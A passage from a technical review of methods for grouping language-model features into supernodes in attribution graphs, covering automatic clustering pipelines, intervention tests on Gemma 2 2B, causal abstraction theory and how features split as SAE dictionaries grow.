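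Most reasonable methods will find the same borders between well-separated clusters. With a silhouette this low, many neurons would probably change clusters if the analyst asked for 50 clusters instead of 64 or used a slightly different measure of similarity. The score also comes from the same profiles that ADAG used to form the clusters, which would normally inflate it. The low score doesn't rule out real groups, because a cluster can have a tight core and a blurred edge.

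The choice of method also depended on how much weight each standard received. Leaving out the rescaling by D gave a better silhouette, 0.27, but very unequal clusters and more opposed pairs. Balanced clusters are easier to read, but a network's mechanisms need not have similar numbers of neurons, so one large group and many small ones could be correct.

### Dallas and Texas in one cluster

ADAG's clusters for the capitals task include some that an analyst working by hand might easily overlook. In one list of 64 labels, 17 begin with "not", meaning that the cluster suppresses certain answers. The hand-drawn diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku had no such group among its main boxes. Many other clusters represent individual states, and most of these have hardly any effect on the Dallas prompt.

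The labels also suggest that 64 clusters may be too many. Six of the suppressing clusters have almost interchangeable labels, including "geography answers", "factual answers" and "direct answers". These clusters may differ in ways the labels don't capture, but we would also expect near-duplicates when an algorithm has to cut a continuous range into a fixed number of pieces. The labels also vary between two lists of what appear to be the same clusters. Cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one and "state tokens" in the other.

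ADAG also has a single cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", whereas people who grouped neurons by hand for the same prompt made separate groups for Dallas and Texas. If both are in one cluster, the step from Dallas to Texas can't appear as an arrow.

The merger probably follows from how ADAG defines similarity. ADAG traces each neuron's inputs back to the prompt and its effects forward to the answer. A neuron that detects Dallas and a later one that represents Texas both depend on the word "Dallas" and both promote "Austin", so their profiles of inputs and effects can be nearly the same even if one neuron activates the other. In the larger model Qwen3 32B, ADAG produced a cluster labelled "Austin Dallas capital", which seems to combine the beginning and end of the chain.

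ADAG labels each cluster by giving its average profiles to language models, which propose descriptions. Another model then predicts the profile from each description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real profiles. On eight hand-drawn groups, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for an expert's. But ADAG picked the best of 20 attempts using the same score, which gave it an advantage over the expert. Some of its descriptions were also strange. For example, the one for the Dallas cluster's inputs mentions Dallas, Virginia Beach and "hard drinks".

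### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues use a much simpler definition. Two features belong together if a language model, GPT-5 mini, judges that their descriptions mean much the same thing for the purposes of the prompt. GPT-5 mini first writes a description of 10 to 35 words for each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions in three phases:

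1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50. It assigns each one to an existing group, leaves it out or, in rare cases, starts a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merging groups that are equivalent, moving misplaced features and dropping groups that seem irrelevant.

The instructions contain many decisions that an analyst would otherwise make. GPT-5 mini must keep features that represent X separate from those that promote the word X, and leave out most features for grammar and punctuation. How finely it divides the features depends on the prompt. For the Dallas question, features for several southern states could share a group while those for Texas have their own. The pipeline costs about 60 cents for a graph of 585 features, so it is cheap to run on many prompts.

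This definition separates Dallas from Texas easily, because texts about the city and texts about the state produce different descriptions. On 100 questions about the capital of a state or country, the pipeline produced a group for the intermediate place in 97 cases. In two of the three failures, the right features were in the graph but the pipeline missed them. In the third, there were no such features.

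Part of this success comes from what GPT-5 mini is given. It gets the original prompt and the model's three most likely answers, and can presumably link Dallas to Texas on its own. The instructions for the third phase also protect groups that stand for an "intermediate reasoning step". The descriptions aren't independent of the question either, since GPT-5 mini has the prompt while writing them, although the instructions allow it to use the prompt only to resolve ambiguity. Patel and colleagues counted a success when a group's label matched the name of the state or country, with some checking by hand.

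GPT-5 mini can't create a Texas group without features whose descriptions mention Texas, so the result is evidence that features associated with Texas are active in Gemma on a prompt that doesn't contain the word. It is weaker evidence about the grouping. A useful control would be to pair the descriptions from the Dallas graph with a prompt about Oakland and see whether the software produces a California group.

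### Why the automatic groups scored higher than human ones

Patel and colleagues compared their pipeline's groups with human groups on 15 graphs. The test was to pick a group's member from ten feature descriptions, and the pipeline's groups scored 93.4% while the human groups scored 66.6%. But the pipeline's groups had about 26 features each, and the human ones had about five. When the pipeline used only the 50 most influential features, its groups had about four features each and scored 80.8%, which cut its lead roughly in half.

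The choice of wrong options may explain some of the full pipeline's remaining lead. The wrong options were ungrouped features from the same graph. People had grouped only about 34 features per graph and left out hundreds, probably including many relevant ones. A leftover feature about basketball players, for example, would be hard to rule out for a group labelled "basketball". The full pipeline had considered every feature and left out the ones that seemed irrelevant, so its wrong options were probably easier to rule out.

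The scores fit this explanation. They stayed between 80.8% and 83.1% when the pipeline considered 50 to 200 features, then jumped to 93.4% when it considered all of them. If the larger groups themselves were more coherent, the scores would probably have risen more gradually.

The other test was to pick out texts that activate a group's features, and the full pipeline led by less than two percentage points. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged instead of GPT-5 mini, the human groups led, 72.0% to 70.9%.

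### Coherent groups that miss the mechanism

Patel and colleagues also tried their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts, where earlier research gave them an idea of what to look for. Some features in language models work out the last digit of a sum, and others estimate its rough size. A useful grouping should separate these two kinds of features.

The pipeline produced 1,885 groups across the graphs, and a language model sorted them by their names. About 65% were named after something visible in the text, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% had names about producing a number. Only 12 groups, or less than 1%, had a name that described an arithmetic mechanism. One graph had a group for digits in years, which doesn't explain how Gemma adds.

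These groups still did well on the interpretability tests. On 20 of the graphs, they scored 87% for picking the right feature description (guessing would give 10%) and 70% for picking the right texts (guessing would give 50%). Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

ADAG did better on addition, even though it had merged Dallas with Texas. Using profiles from all 10,000 two-digit problems, it formed clusters such as "sums near 42", which is active mainly when the total is near 40 or 140. A description based on a few internet texts would probably miss this pattern, because few such texts contain addition problems. But the difference between a city and its state is obvious from such texts and hard to see in profiles that connect only the prompt and the answer.

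The two pipelines also differ in how they treat units that don't fit any group. ADAG has to put every neuron in a cluster, while Patel and colleagues' pipeline can leave units ungrouped. When they ran it on Gemma's neurons, it grouped only 21.6% of them, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features for the same prompts. For the question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons. Many neurons may have no clear meaning on their own, or the texts that activate them most may be a poor guide to what they do on a given prompt. In either case, a method that must assign every neuron will produce clusters that look more complete than the evidence supports.

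### Assigning roles with a few probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo avoid relying on whatever texts happen to activate a feature most. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt, and in its answer if that is available, and writes four or five probe prompts about them. For Dallas, the probes include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The software records where each feature is most active in each probe, then applies fixed rules in the following order and stops at the first one that fits:

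1. A *dictionary* feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes, and on no other word.
2. A *say-X* feature is in layer 7 or later and almost always peaks on function words such as "is" or "the". Its highest activation on a function word must exceed its highest activation on a content word by at least half of its overall maximum.
3. A *relationship* feature is active across much of the text, with a sparsity score below 0.45.
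4. A *concept* feature usually peaks on content words, but not always on the same one. This rule also catches any remaining features in the lowest layers, which the software treats as a second kind of dictionary feature.

Features that fit none of the rules stay out of the graph. The software names each of the others after the word on which it is most active. For a say-X feature, the software searches up to seven tokens away for the content word that the feature seems to promote. Features with the same role and name go into the same supernode.

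The extra prompts can help identify what a feature does. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature is most active on "is", so it looks like a feature for that word. On the probe prompts, it also peaks on "as" and "the", and its highest activation is on a "the" just before "capital", so the software names it "Say (capital)". A researcher who disagrees can see which measurements led to that name and change the threshold.

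However, the rules can only name a feature after a word in one of the prompts. "Texas" is in the probes because the language model that wrote them had identified Texas as the missing step. If Gemma had used an intermediate concept that the probes didn't include, no group could have been named after it. The rules also depend on a list of 87 English function words. When Birardi and Paulo tried the rules on a French prompt, the grouping failed until they added French function words.

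### Covering more of the graph

For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo started with 1,182 features and placed 458 of them in eight supernodes: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas" and "Austin", plus say-X groups for "capital", "Texas" and "Austin". A published human-made version of the graph has five groups with 21 features in total, or 22 according to the paper's appendix.

They compared the two versions on two Neuronpedia scores, completeness and replacement. Completeness here counts only the input that comes from grouped features. Replacement is the share of all influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through grouped features. The automatic version scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, and the human version scored 0.70 and 0.30.

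The automatic groups therefore account for more of the computation, but they use about 22 times as many features. The human annotator seems to have chosen influential features, and adding hundreds more raised the replacement score by less than a factor of two. Both scores depend only on which features are in some group, so they don't measure the quality of the groups. For example, moving half of the "Texas" features into "Austin" would leave both scores unchanged.

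A better check is whether a feature stays in the same group when the prompt changes. Birardi and Paulo looked at features that appeared in the graphs for two different states. In 76.6% of cases, the feature was in the same supernode both times. In another 16.2%, it moved to the corresponding supernode for the new state, and in 7.3% it moved somewhere unrelated. For questions about who wrote a book, the share of unrelated moves rose to 39.7%, although Birardi and Paulo suspect that their software matched literary names poorly.

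Birardi and Paulo consider moves to a corresponding group appropriate. For example, between the graphs for Dallas and Oakland, 15 features moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)", and four moved from "Texas" to "California". But a feature that is grouped under "Texas" on one prompt and "California" on another may represent something more general, such as being a US state. In that case, the group's name describes the feature's role in one answer, and a reader could easily mistake it for what the feature represents.

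### Testing the four roles

The four roles came from hand-drawn supernodes in earlier studies, so Birardi and Paulo checked whether automatic clustering would produce the same categories. They clustered about 8,000 features from four kinds of factual question, using six of the measurements behind the rules. The three methods they used gave different numbers of clusters, none of them four. One that looks for dense regions found 13, and repeated merging gave its best results at about 8. The third, which fits overlapping bell-shaped clouds to the data and penalises extra clouds, did best with about 10.

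They then compared the clusters with the roles using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together. Identical groupings score 1, and agreement by chance scores about 0. The index was 0.51 for four k-means clusters and 0.62 for about ten clusters from the third method. The roles clearly aren't arbitrary, but they also aren't the groups a clustering method would produce.

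The agreement varied a lot between subjects. With four clusters, the index was 0.60 for questions about products and 0.50 for books, but only 0.35 for state capitals and 0.24 for paintings. The low figure for state capitals is surprising because Birardi and Paulo developed the method on that task. They attribute it partly to the dictionary role, which appears to combine two distinct groups, features that detect a single word and features from early layers that the last rule adds because they fit nowhere else.

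Even an index of 0.6 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clusters and the rules use the same measurements, which makes some agreement almost inevitable. A separate test could check whether features with the same role have similar edges in the attribution graph, since the rules don't use the edges.

The appendix also reports that moving each of the four main thresholds up or down by 10% changed the role of only 0.05% to 1.5% of the features. Yet the main text lists sensitivity to the thresholds as unmeasured and says the authors did not formally test changes of 10–20%. They may have meant a broader test that repeats the whole pipeline, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

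The appendix result shows that few features are so close to a threshold that a slight adjustment would change their roles, but it doesn't show that four is the right number of roles. If a population has ten clusters and the analyst draws borders through the gaps between some of them, moving the borders slightly will change very little. Birardi and Paulo accept this reading and call their roles a deliberate "coarse-graining" of a finer structure.

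### Readable labels from random networks

All three pipelines produce groups with readable names, such as "Texas" or "say a capital", which a reader may take as a sign that the software has found a real part of the model's reasoning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much such readability proves for single features. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which haven't learned anything about capitals or any other subject.

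They made some copies by replacing every weight with random noise that had the same average and variance as the trained weights. In others, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, and randomised the rest. They also used the models' actual weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even when the token was repeated.

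A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature from the texts that activated it. To score the explanation, the model was shown texts with certain tokens marked in a separate call and judged whether those tokens activate the feature. For Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random copies overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The difference between the trained model and the random copies was larger in small models, where the random copies did worse.

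This is probably because text already has a lot of structure before a network processes it. Each word is rare, and a random network maps the same word to similar activations each time. An SAE can turn this regularity into a feature for "Dallas", which is easy to explain and will pass the test. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on chess games did find better features in trained networks. They suggest this is because useful chess concepts, such as a fork, needn't be rare the way words are.

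However, Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks differed in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random copies, features tended to fire on one token or a few, and this didn't change much in later layers. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The interpretability scores didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore claim that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found something of value in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing of value there.

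Korznikov and colleagues' results with partly random SAEs trained on intact language models suggest the same thing. These SAEs were also almost as good as ordinary ones at detecting known concepts with single features, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.72.

Neither experiment involved supernodes, but the problem probably applies to them too. If a random network can produce several features that fire on "Dallas", a language model would group them, name the group correctly and identify its members later. The group would be coherent even though the network had not learned that Dallas is in Texas. The groups for digits and plus signs on the addition prompts may be examples of this in a trained model.

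This makes some labels more informative than others. A "Dallas" or "capital" group on the Dallas prompt could just reflect the words in the question. A "Texas" group is better evidence of something learned, because its features are active even though the word isn't in the prompt, and a random network wouldn't be expected to connect Dallas with Texas. For the same reason, finding the intermediate place in 97 of 100 graphs is stronger evidence than the 93.4% detection score. It still doesn't show that Gemma's answer depends on the Texas features, or that all the features in the group have the same function. Birardi and Paulo cite the random-network result as a reason to test supernodes by changing them inside the model and comparing the effect with that of changing random groups of the same size.

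## Testing whether a supernode acts as one causal variable

An arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" implies that the value of the "Texas" supernode alone determines its downstream effect. Researchers have to test this by changing the activations of the grouped features inside the model and comparing the result with the prediction from the diagram, because a readable label can't establish it.

### Two routes to the same result

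The theory of causal abstraction makes this comparison precise. A function τ translates each state of the network into a state of the diagram, for example by adding up the activations in each group. A second function, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the diagram. An analyst can then intervene on the network, let it run and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and run the diagram. *Causal Abstraction* requires the two routes to agree for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the diagram:

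τ(network run with i) = diagram run with ω(i)

For a supernode to act as one causal variable, setting its value in the network must give the same result as setting that value in the simplified causal model, whichever individual feature values the analyst uses to produce it.

To simplify a network in this way, the analyst ignores some components, merges others into groups, and treats several states of a group as the same value. The last operation can fail even when the group is sensible. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, warn against replacing variables X, Y and Z with their sum if settings with the same sum can lead to different outcomes.

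The answer also depends on which interventions the diagram has to cover. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 voters belong to three groups, and a campaign can run two advertisements. A simplified model that records only each group's total vote correctly predicts the effect of the advertisements, but it has no clear counterpart to changing one person's vote. Similarly, a diagram of supernodes might correctly predict the effects of changing the prompt but be wrong about the effects of editing a single feature.

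### A pair that one number can't replace

Suppose a group has two features with activations a and b, and two later features receive the inputs 3a + b and a + 3b. These inputs are (6, 2) when (a, b) = (2, 0) and (2, 6) when (a, b) = (0, 2). The sum a + b is 2 in both cases, so it can't determine the inputs. Other weighted sums can't either, because each has the same value for some different pairs (a, b), and different pairs always produce different inputs.

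Suppose a and b are always equal on real inputs. The state (1, 1) gives (4, 4), and (2, 2) gives (8, 8). Each reader gets twice the sum of a and b, so the sum is enough to predict what both readers get. But if an analyst sets a to zero in the state (1, 1), the sum falls to 1 and the rule predicts (2, 2), while the readers get (1, 3). The group acts as one variable on every real input, but not when someone edits one of its members.

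For larger groups, put the weights in a matrix W with one row for each reader and one column for each member. If x lists the members' activations, the readers receive Wx. One weighted sum determines all of these inputs in every state exactly when W has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row:

W = uvᵀ, so Wx = u(v · x)

The group's value is then v · x, which need not be the plain sum, and u gives the strength of each reader's response. For example, readers that receive 3a + b and 6a + 2b satisfy the condition, but the number they share is 3a + b, not a + b. If the states that actually occur all lie along one line through zero, as when a always equals b, one number is enough for those states whatever the rank of W.

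Real weights will rarely have a rank of exactly one, so it helps to measure how close they come. In the first example, the readers respond twice as strongly when a and b change together as when they change by the same amount in opposite directions. If a and b vary independently and equally, the best single-number summary of a and b accounts for 16/20, or 80%, of the variation in what the readers receive. An analyst could calculate this share for a supernode from the weights in its attribution graph, without running the model again.

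The condition can also be too strict. Beckers and Halpern discuss a linear system in which each input's weights add up to the same total. Our example has this property. The weights for a and for b each add up to 4, so the two readers together receive 4(a + b). If the rest of the network uses only their combined input, the plain sum is an adequate summary, and the difference between (6, 2) and (2, 6) doesn't matter. So whether a supernode acts as one variable depends on how far downstream the analyst looks.

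### What a swap can detect

An interchange intervention replaces a group's activations with those it had on another prompt, the donor. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

The swapped activations are realistic because the group had them on a real prompt, but this limits what the test can detect. If a and b are equal on all real inputs, every donor supplies an equal pair, so every swap succeeds even if the readers weight the two features differently.

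Scaling a whole group has a similar limitation. Doubling the group's activations from (2, 0) to (4, 0) doubles the readers' inputs from (6, 2) to (12, 4). This happens for any group with linear readers, however poorly its members match, because scaling keeps the proportions between members the same. A better test would change the proportions and keep the total fixed, for example by moving the group from (1, 1) to (2, 0). If only the total matters, nothing downstream should change, but here the readers' inputs would change from (4, 4) to (6, 2).

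We should therefore separate three claims about a supernode labelled "Texas". The first is that the group affects the answer. The second is that it carries the labelled content, so replacing Texas with California changes the answer accordingly. The third and strongest is that its members are interchangeable, so only their combined value matters. An intervention can support either of the first two claims without supporting the third.

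### Swapping states, books and painters

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups from their probe-prompt pipeline by trying to make Gemma 2 2B answer a different question from the one in the prompt. To swap Dallas for Oakland, they suppressed the features in the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin and amplified the features for Oakland, California and Sacramento, which came from a separate graph. By default, they added −2 times each old feature's usual output to the model's running state, which more than cancelled that output, and 20 times each new feature's output. They counted the swap as a success if the new answer, or a distinctive part of it, appeared in the model's short continuation.

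Attention patterns can change freely during these runs, which makes the test harder to pass than constrained patching, where fixed attention guarantees some of the effects. But it is easier to pass than a strict interchange intervention, because the new features are far stronger than they would normally be and some of them promote the new answer directly. For example, it isn't very surprising that amplifying a "Say (Sacramento)" group produces "Sacramento".

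Birardi and Paulo therefore compared the labelled groups with two kinds of control, random sets and influence-matched sets. The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled groups, but came from outside all the groups for the concepts in question. For each swap, they drew three random sets and kept the best result. To build the influence-matched sets, they took the features with the most influence on the answer, in order, until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups.

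| Question | Swaps | Labelled groups, best subset and strength | All labelled groups, best strength | Random sets | Influence-matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.1% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 15.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 11.1% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

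The labelled groups do best on all four kinds of question, although the result for paintings is weak. The influence-matched comparison covered only 56 of the painting swaps, and the labelled groups' lead there could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

For state capitals, Birardi and Paulo's appendix gives a success rate of 4.6% for individual random sets at the default strength, but only 0.7% for the best of three sets. The best of three can't succeed less often than the average set, so one of these figures is probably wrong, or the scoring differed. Both are far below the result for the labelled groups.

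### How much the search adds

Each question has three fields: the input (the city), the intermediate step (the state) and the answer (the capital). Birardi and Paulo got the 72.8% figure by trying all seven combinations of these fields for each swap and keeping the best.

They also searched for a better strength when a swap failed. The software tried seven values from 0.1 to 20 and stopped at the first success. If none worked, it found the interval in which the model's output changed most sharply and tried six more values there. In one swap from Ohio to Oklahoma, a strength of 20 made the model begin with "AddTagHelper", a fragment of computer code, while a strength of 5 produced the right answer. Birardi and Paulo also tried strengths of 50 to 200 on 80 near misses, and none of those swaps succeeded.

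The controls had the same search over strengths but not over the seven combinations, so it is fairer to compare the influence-matched sets with the column where all the labelled groups are used together. For state capitals, the labelled groups still lead by 43.1% to 4.2%. For books, the lead shrinks to 15.6% to 4.4%, so most of the success there depends on choosing the right fields.

Swaps can succeed more often when one field is left out. At the default strength, 43.6% of state swaps worked with only the state and capital groups, but adding the city group lowered this to about 31%. For books, adding the character's name to the book and author lowered the success rate from 66.7% to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that input features represent what is in the prompt, whereas the others represent what the model should output. Amplifying Oakland when the prompt still contains "Dallas" may therefore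 give the later layers conflicting information.

This reason supports a general rule, such as always leaving out the input, but not choosing a combination for each swap after seeing which one works. Birardi and Paulo found that the best combination depended mostly on the new state rather than the old one. One could therefore choose a combination for each new state using some of the old states and test it on the rest, which would show how much of the 72.8% remains when the choice is made before seeing the test results.

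### Forty-nine swaps into Dallas

Birardi and Paulo had a human-made set of groups only for the Dallas prompt, so they also ran a smaller comparison. They started from each of the other 49 states and tried to change the answer to "Austin". The automatic groups succeeded in 40 cases, the human groups in 38, and the 100 most influential features, amplified as a single set, in six.

Each swap needed about four amplified features with the human groups and about 97 with the automatic groups. Successful swaps also used a lower strength with the human groups, with a median of 2.0 compared with 4.1. The automatic pipeline chose the features to suppress in every condition, so the comparison covers only the features that promote the new answer.

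When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels of the human groups, none of the 49 swaps worked. The groups contained the same features, but the software uses the labels to decide which of them to amplify, so it amplified the wrong ones. This suggests that the labels contain useful information, but the control is imperfect because the features amplified after shuffling had less than a third as much influence on the answer.

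An earlier version of the experiment helps explain why the labels are useful. In it, Birardi and Paulo had the software divide the most influential features by their automatic labels and try the seven combinations. The top 21 features succeeded for 63% of the states, and the top 200 for 82%. Without the labels, the same sets succeeded for 6% and 2%. Birardi and Paulo rejected this version as unfair because the control used the labels it was meant to be tested against.

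About 90% of the top 21 features were already in the automatic groups, so ranking by influence had found many of the right features, but it could not separate the features for Dallas from those for Texas and Austin. Much of the benefit of the labels therefore seems to come from sorting influential features by role, which lets the experimenter leave some out.

### Why random features remove the answer too

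For three of the four kinds of question, the random sets removed the original answer more often than the labelled groups did. For books, the original answer disappeared in 88.1% of the random runs and 64.4% of the labelled ones. For paintings, the figures were 74.4% and 37.8%. State capitals were the exception, with 83.4% for the random sets and 92.8% for the labelled groups.

Birardi and Paulo explain that suppressing an answer is much easier than producing a specific new one. Any large enough disturbance can stop the original answer from ranking first, but only features with the right content can make "Sacramento" the top answer. The random runs also amplified unrelated features by a factor of 20, which probably added enough noise to displace many answers even when the suppressed features had little to do with them.

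Ameisen and colleagues tested the hand-drawn acronym groups without random sets, so the loss of "DAG" was weak evidence on its own. The replacement answers were more informative because they kept the D and the A but lost the G, a pattern that a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce. Birardi and Paulo likewise rely mainly on whether the new answer appears. With all the labelled groups at the default strength, the original capital disappeared and the new one failed to appear in 63.3% of the state swaps.

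### Groups with the wrong content

Some of the failures show that a group can have a strong and specific effect without representing exactly what its label suggests. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model answered with Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. Changing the strength of the swap didn't correct the answer. Birardi and Paulo conclude that the "Kansas" features seem to encode Kansas cities rather than Topeka specifically.

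This is a problem for the two-step explanation, because if the group simply set the variable "state" to Kansas, the rest of the mechanism should have retrieved the capital. The group carries some information about Kansas, but an arrow from "Kansas" to "say Topeka" would be misleading.

Birardi and Paulo got a similar result with companies in a swap from Windows to Oculus, where the model should have named the founder, Palmer Luckey. When they amplified only the company group, the probability of "Rift", the name of an Oculus headset, rose to about 55%, while "Palmer" stayed near zero. They infer that the company groups encode the identity of a product.

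Questions about paintings have the further problem that the answer is a first name, such as "Claude", which has many associations besides Monet. The painter's group also overlaps with the group for the first name, and error nodes are more common than for the other questions, at 17%. The low success rate may therefore reflect missing features as much as poor grouping.

### Doubling and removing the intermediate step

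Patel and colleagues concentrated on the intermediate step, using constrained patching to change the groups for the state or country. Doubling these groups made the correct capital more likely, and setting them to zero made it less likely. Both effects also appeared on prompts the model had originally answered wrongly.

This test has some advantages over the entity swaps. A factor of two is much closer to normal operation than a factor of 20, and the intervention leaves out the groups that directly promote the answer. The increase after doubling is stronger evidence than the decrease after removal, because a random disturbance would usually make a correct answer less likely.

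However, the experiment doesn't replace Texas with California, so it can't show whether the later layers treat the group as a general "state" variable. Doubling or removing a group that promoted "Austin" directly would produce the same results. Both changes also scale all members together, so they can't show whether the proportions between the members matter.

### What the experiments establish

There is good evidence that these groups matter. For three of the four kinds of question, labelled groups redirect the answer much more often than random or influential features do. Patel and colleagues also both raised and lowered the probability of the correct answer.

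The evidence that the groups carry the labelled content is also substantial but uneven. Swaps that change only the intermediate step are the most relevant, because they rely least on features that name the answer. At the default strength, swapping only the book's features made the model name the new book's author in 63.3% of cases, and swapping only the state's features made it name the new capital in 24.1%. The "Kansas" group and the company groups show that a label can identify roughly the right topic and still misdescribe the variable.

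None of these experiments shows that a group's members are interchangeable. They swap, suppress or scale whole groups, but none changes the mix of activations within a group while keeping a combined value fixed. Birardi and Paulo don't claim to have fully identified hidden variables in the model.

One of their results suggests that the mix matters. When they tried to redirect questions about other companies to Facebook, amplifying all 67 relevant features sometimes worked. Amplifying only the one, three, five or ten most influential features never did, even at a strength of 200. If the features were interchangeable, a few of them at high strength should have worked too. But the tests with fewer features didn't go below a strength of 20, and many other swaps worked only at lower strengths, so the result isn't conclusive.

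The human groups succeeded with about four features per swap, which shows that many features in the automatic groups were unnecessary for producing "Austin". Those features may contribute nothing, or they may have other effects that this test doesn't measure, so the result doesn't settle the question either.

### When the mapping is too flexible

In the supernode experiments, analysts or software choose the groups before the swaps. A more flexible method, distributed alignment search, learns where in a layer a variable might be. It applies a reversible map from the layer's activations to new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between two runs, and adjusts the map until the outputs match the predictions of a simple algorithm. Researchers usually restrict the map to rotations or similar linear maps.

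Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this restriction is essential. Without it, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that can produce it.

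Unlimited maps are a problem because they let two features count as one variable even when no part of the network uses them as one. For example, we could combine the activations a = 2.5 and b = 1.7 into the single number 21.57 by alternating their digits. Another function could then recover both activations from this number and calculate 3a + b and a + 3b.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that the problem also occurs in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. With a flexible map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

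One reply is that such a map has memorised its examples. Sutter and colleagues point out that their proof describes a form of extreme overfitting and doesn't guarantee that a map will work on new inputs. When they tested maps on names not used in training, accuracy was low. Linear maps also followed the model's actual ability more closely as the model trained, which makes them more credible. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be if the network may encode information non-linearly.

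*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this problem to the question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It also notes that, at the time, no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. If that is still true, allowing only linear maps excludes little of importance.

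Supernode swaps are much less prone to this kind of overfitting, because they use existing features and no learned map. Birardi and Paulo chose the fields and strength for each swap, but seven combinations of fields and a handful of strengths are too few to fit arbitrary answers. With the same search over strengths, the random sets almost never succeeded on most of the questions.

### Illusions with linear directions

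Even if the map is restricted to linear changes, changing a single direction in a layer can create an illusion of causal structure, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose one coordinate is −1 for masculine words and +1 for feminine words, but it doesn't affect anything later in the network. A second coordinate could change the output, but it is zero on all normal inputs. A masculine prompt is then at (−1, 0) and a feminine one at (1, 0).

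If an analyst swaps only the component along the diagonal between these two coordinates, the masculine prompt moves to (0, 1). This activates the second coordinate, which changes the output. The intervention has used gender information in the first coordinate, which the network ignores, to activate a second coordinate that is normally inactive. The changed output makes it look as if the network uses the diagonal direction to represent gender.

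Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an intervention isn't necessarily wrong because it uses parts of the activation space that later layers ignore. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in which the direction that controls the output isn't dormant. They imagine a language model with a direction that affects whether the next verb is singular or plural, and add a neuron that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine the two so that changing the subject from "man" to "woman" appears to make the verb plural, even though the model has no such rule.

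In their 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues also found such false features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm's behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

Swapping a whole supernode avoids the diagonal trick if each feature takes its own value from the donor prompt. In the example, the masculine prompt's coordinates would become (1, 0), so the dormant coordinate would stay at zero and the output wouldn't change. But as with suppression, a successful swap can still make an inactive member appear responsible for another feature's effect.

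Strong amplification brings back some of the original concern, because a feature at 20 times its normal strength might affect later layers in ways it never does in ordinary use. A swap at a strength of 1 would be more convincing, since the new features would be about as active as they are on their own prompts. Most of the successes Birardi and Paulo found by searching were at strengths near 2.4 or 6.9.

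## One feature becomes many as the dictionary grows

Supernodes are made of features, and the features depend on the size of the dictionary, so some of the grouping happens before an analyst opens the graph. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first described how features change with dictionary size in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion samples of MLP activations from a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons.

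The SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. That feature seemed to fire on all base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 features had three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it fired on base64 that decodes to readable text. One clue was its response to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces.

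An SAE learns only from activations, so a feature's effect on the next token is a separate test of whether a split is real. The base64 features pass this test because they affect the model's predictions differently. The feature for digits promotes further digits much less than the others do, because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. Features for "the" also differ in their effects. A general one for mathematical prose promotes words such as "denominator" and "remainder", while a narrower version from the largest of the three dictionaries fires in machine-learning text and promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

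Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return a set of "true features", many of them tightly clustered in similar directions. A small dictionary would then cover each cluster with one broad feature and fairly summarize a larger dictionary. But they also noticed that the refinement was "more complex than a tree". Features at one dictionary size could both split and merge to form the features at the next.

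### Why training rewards narrower features

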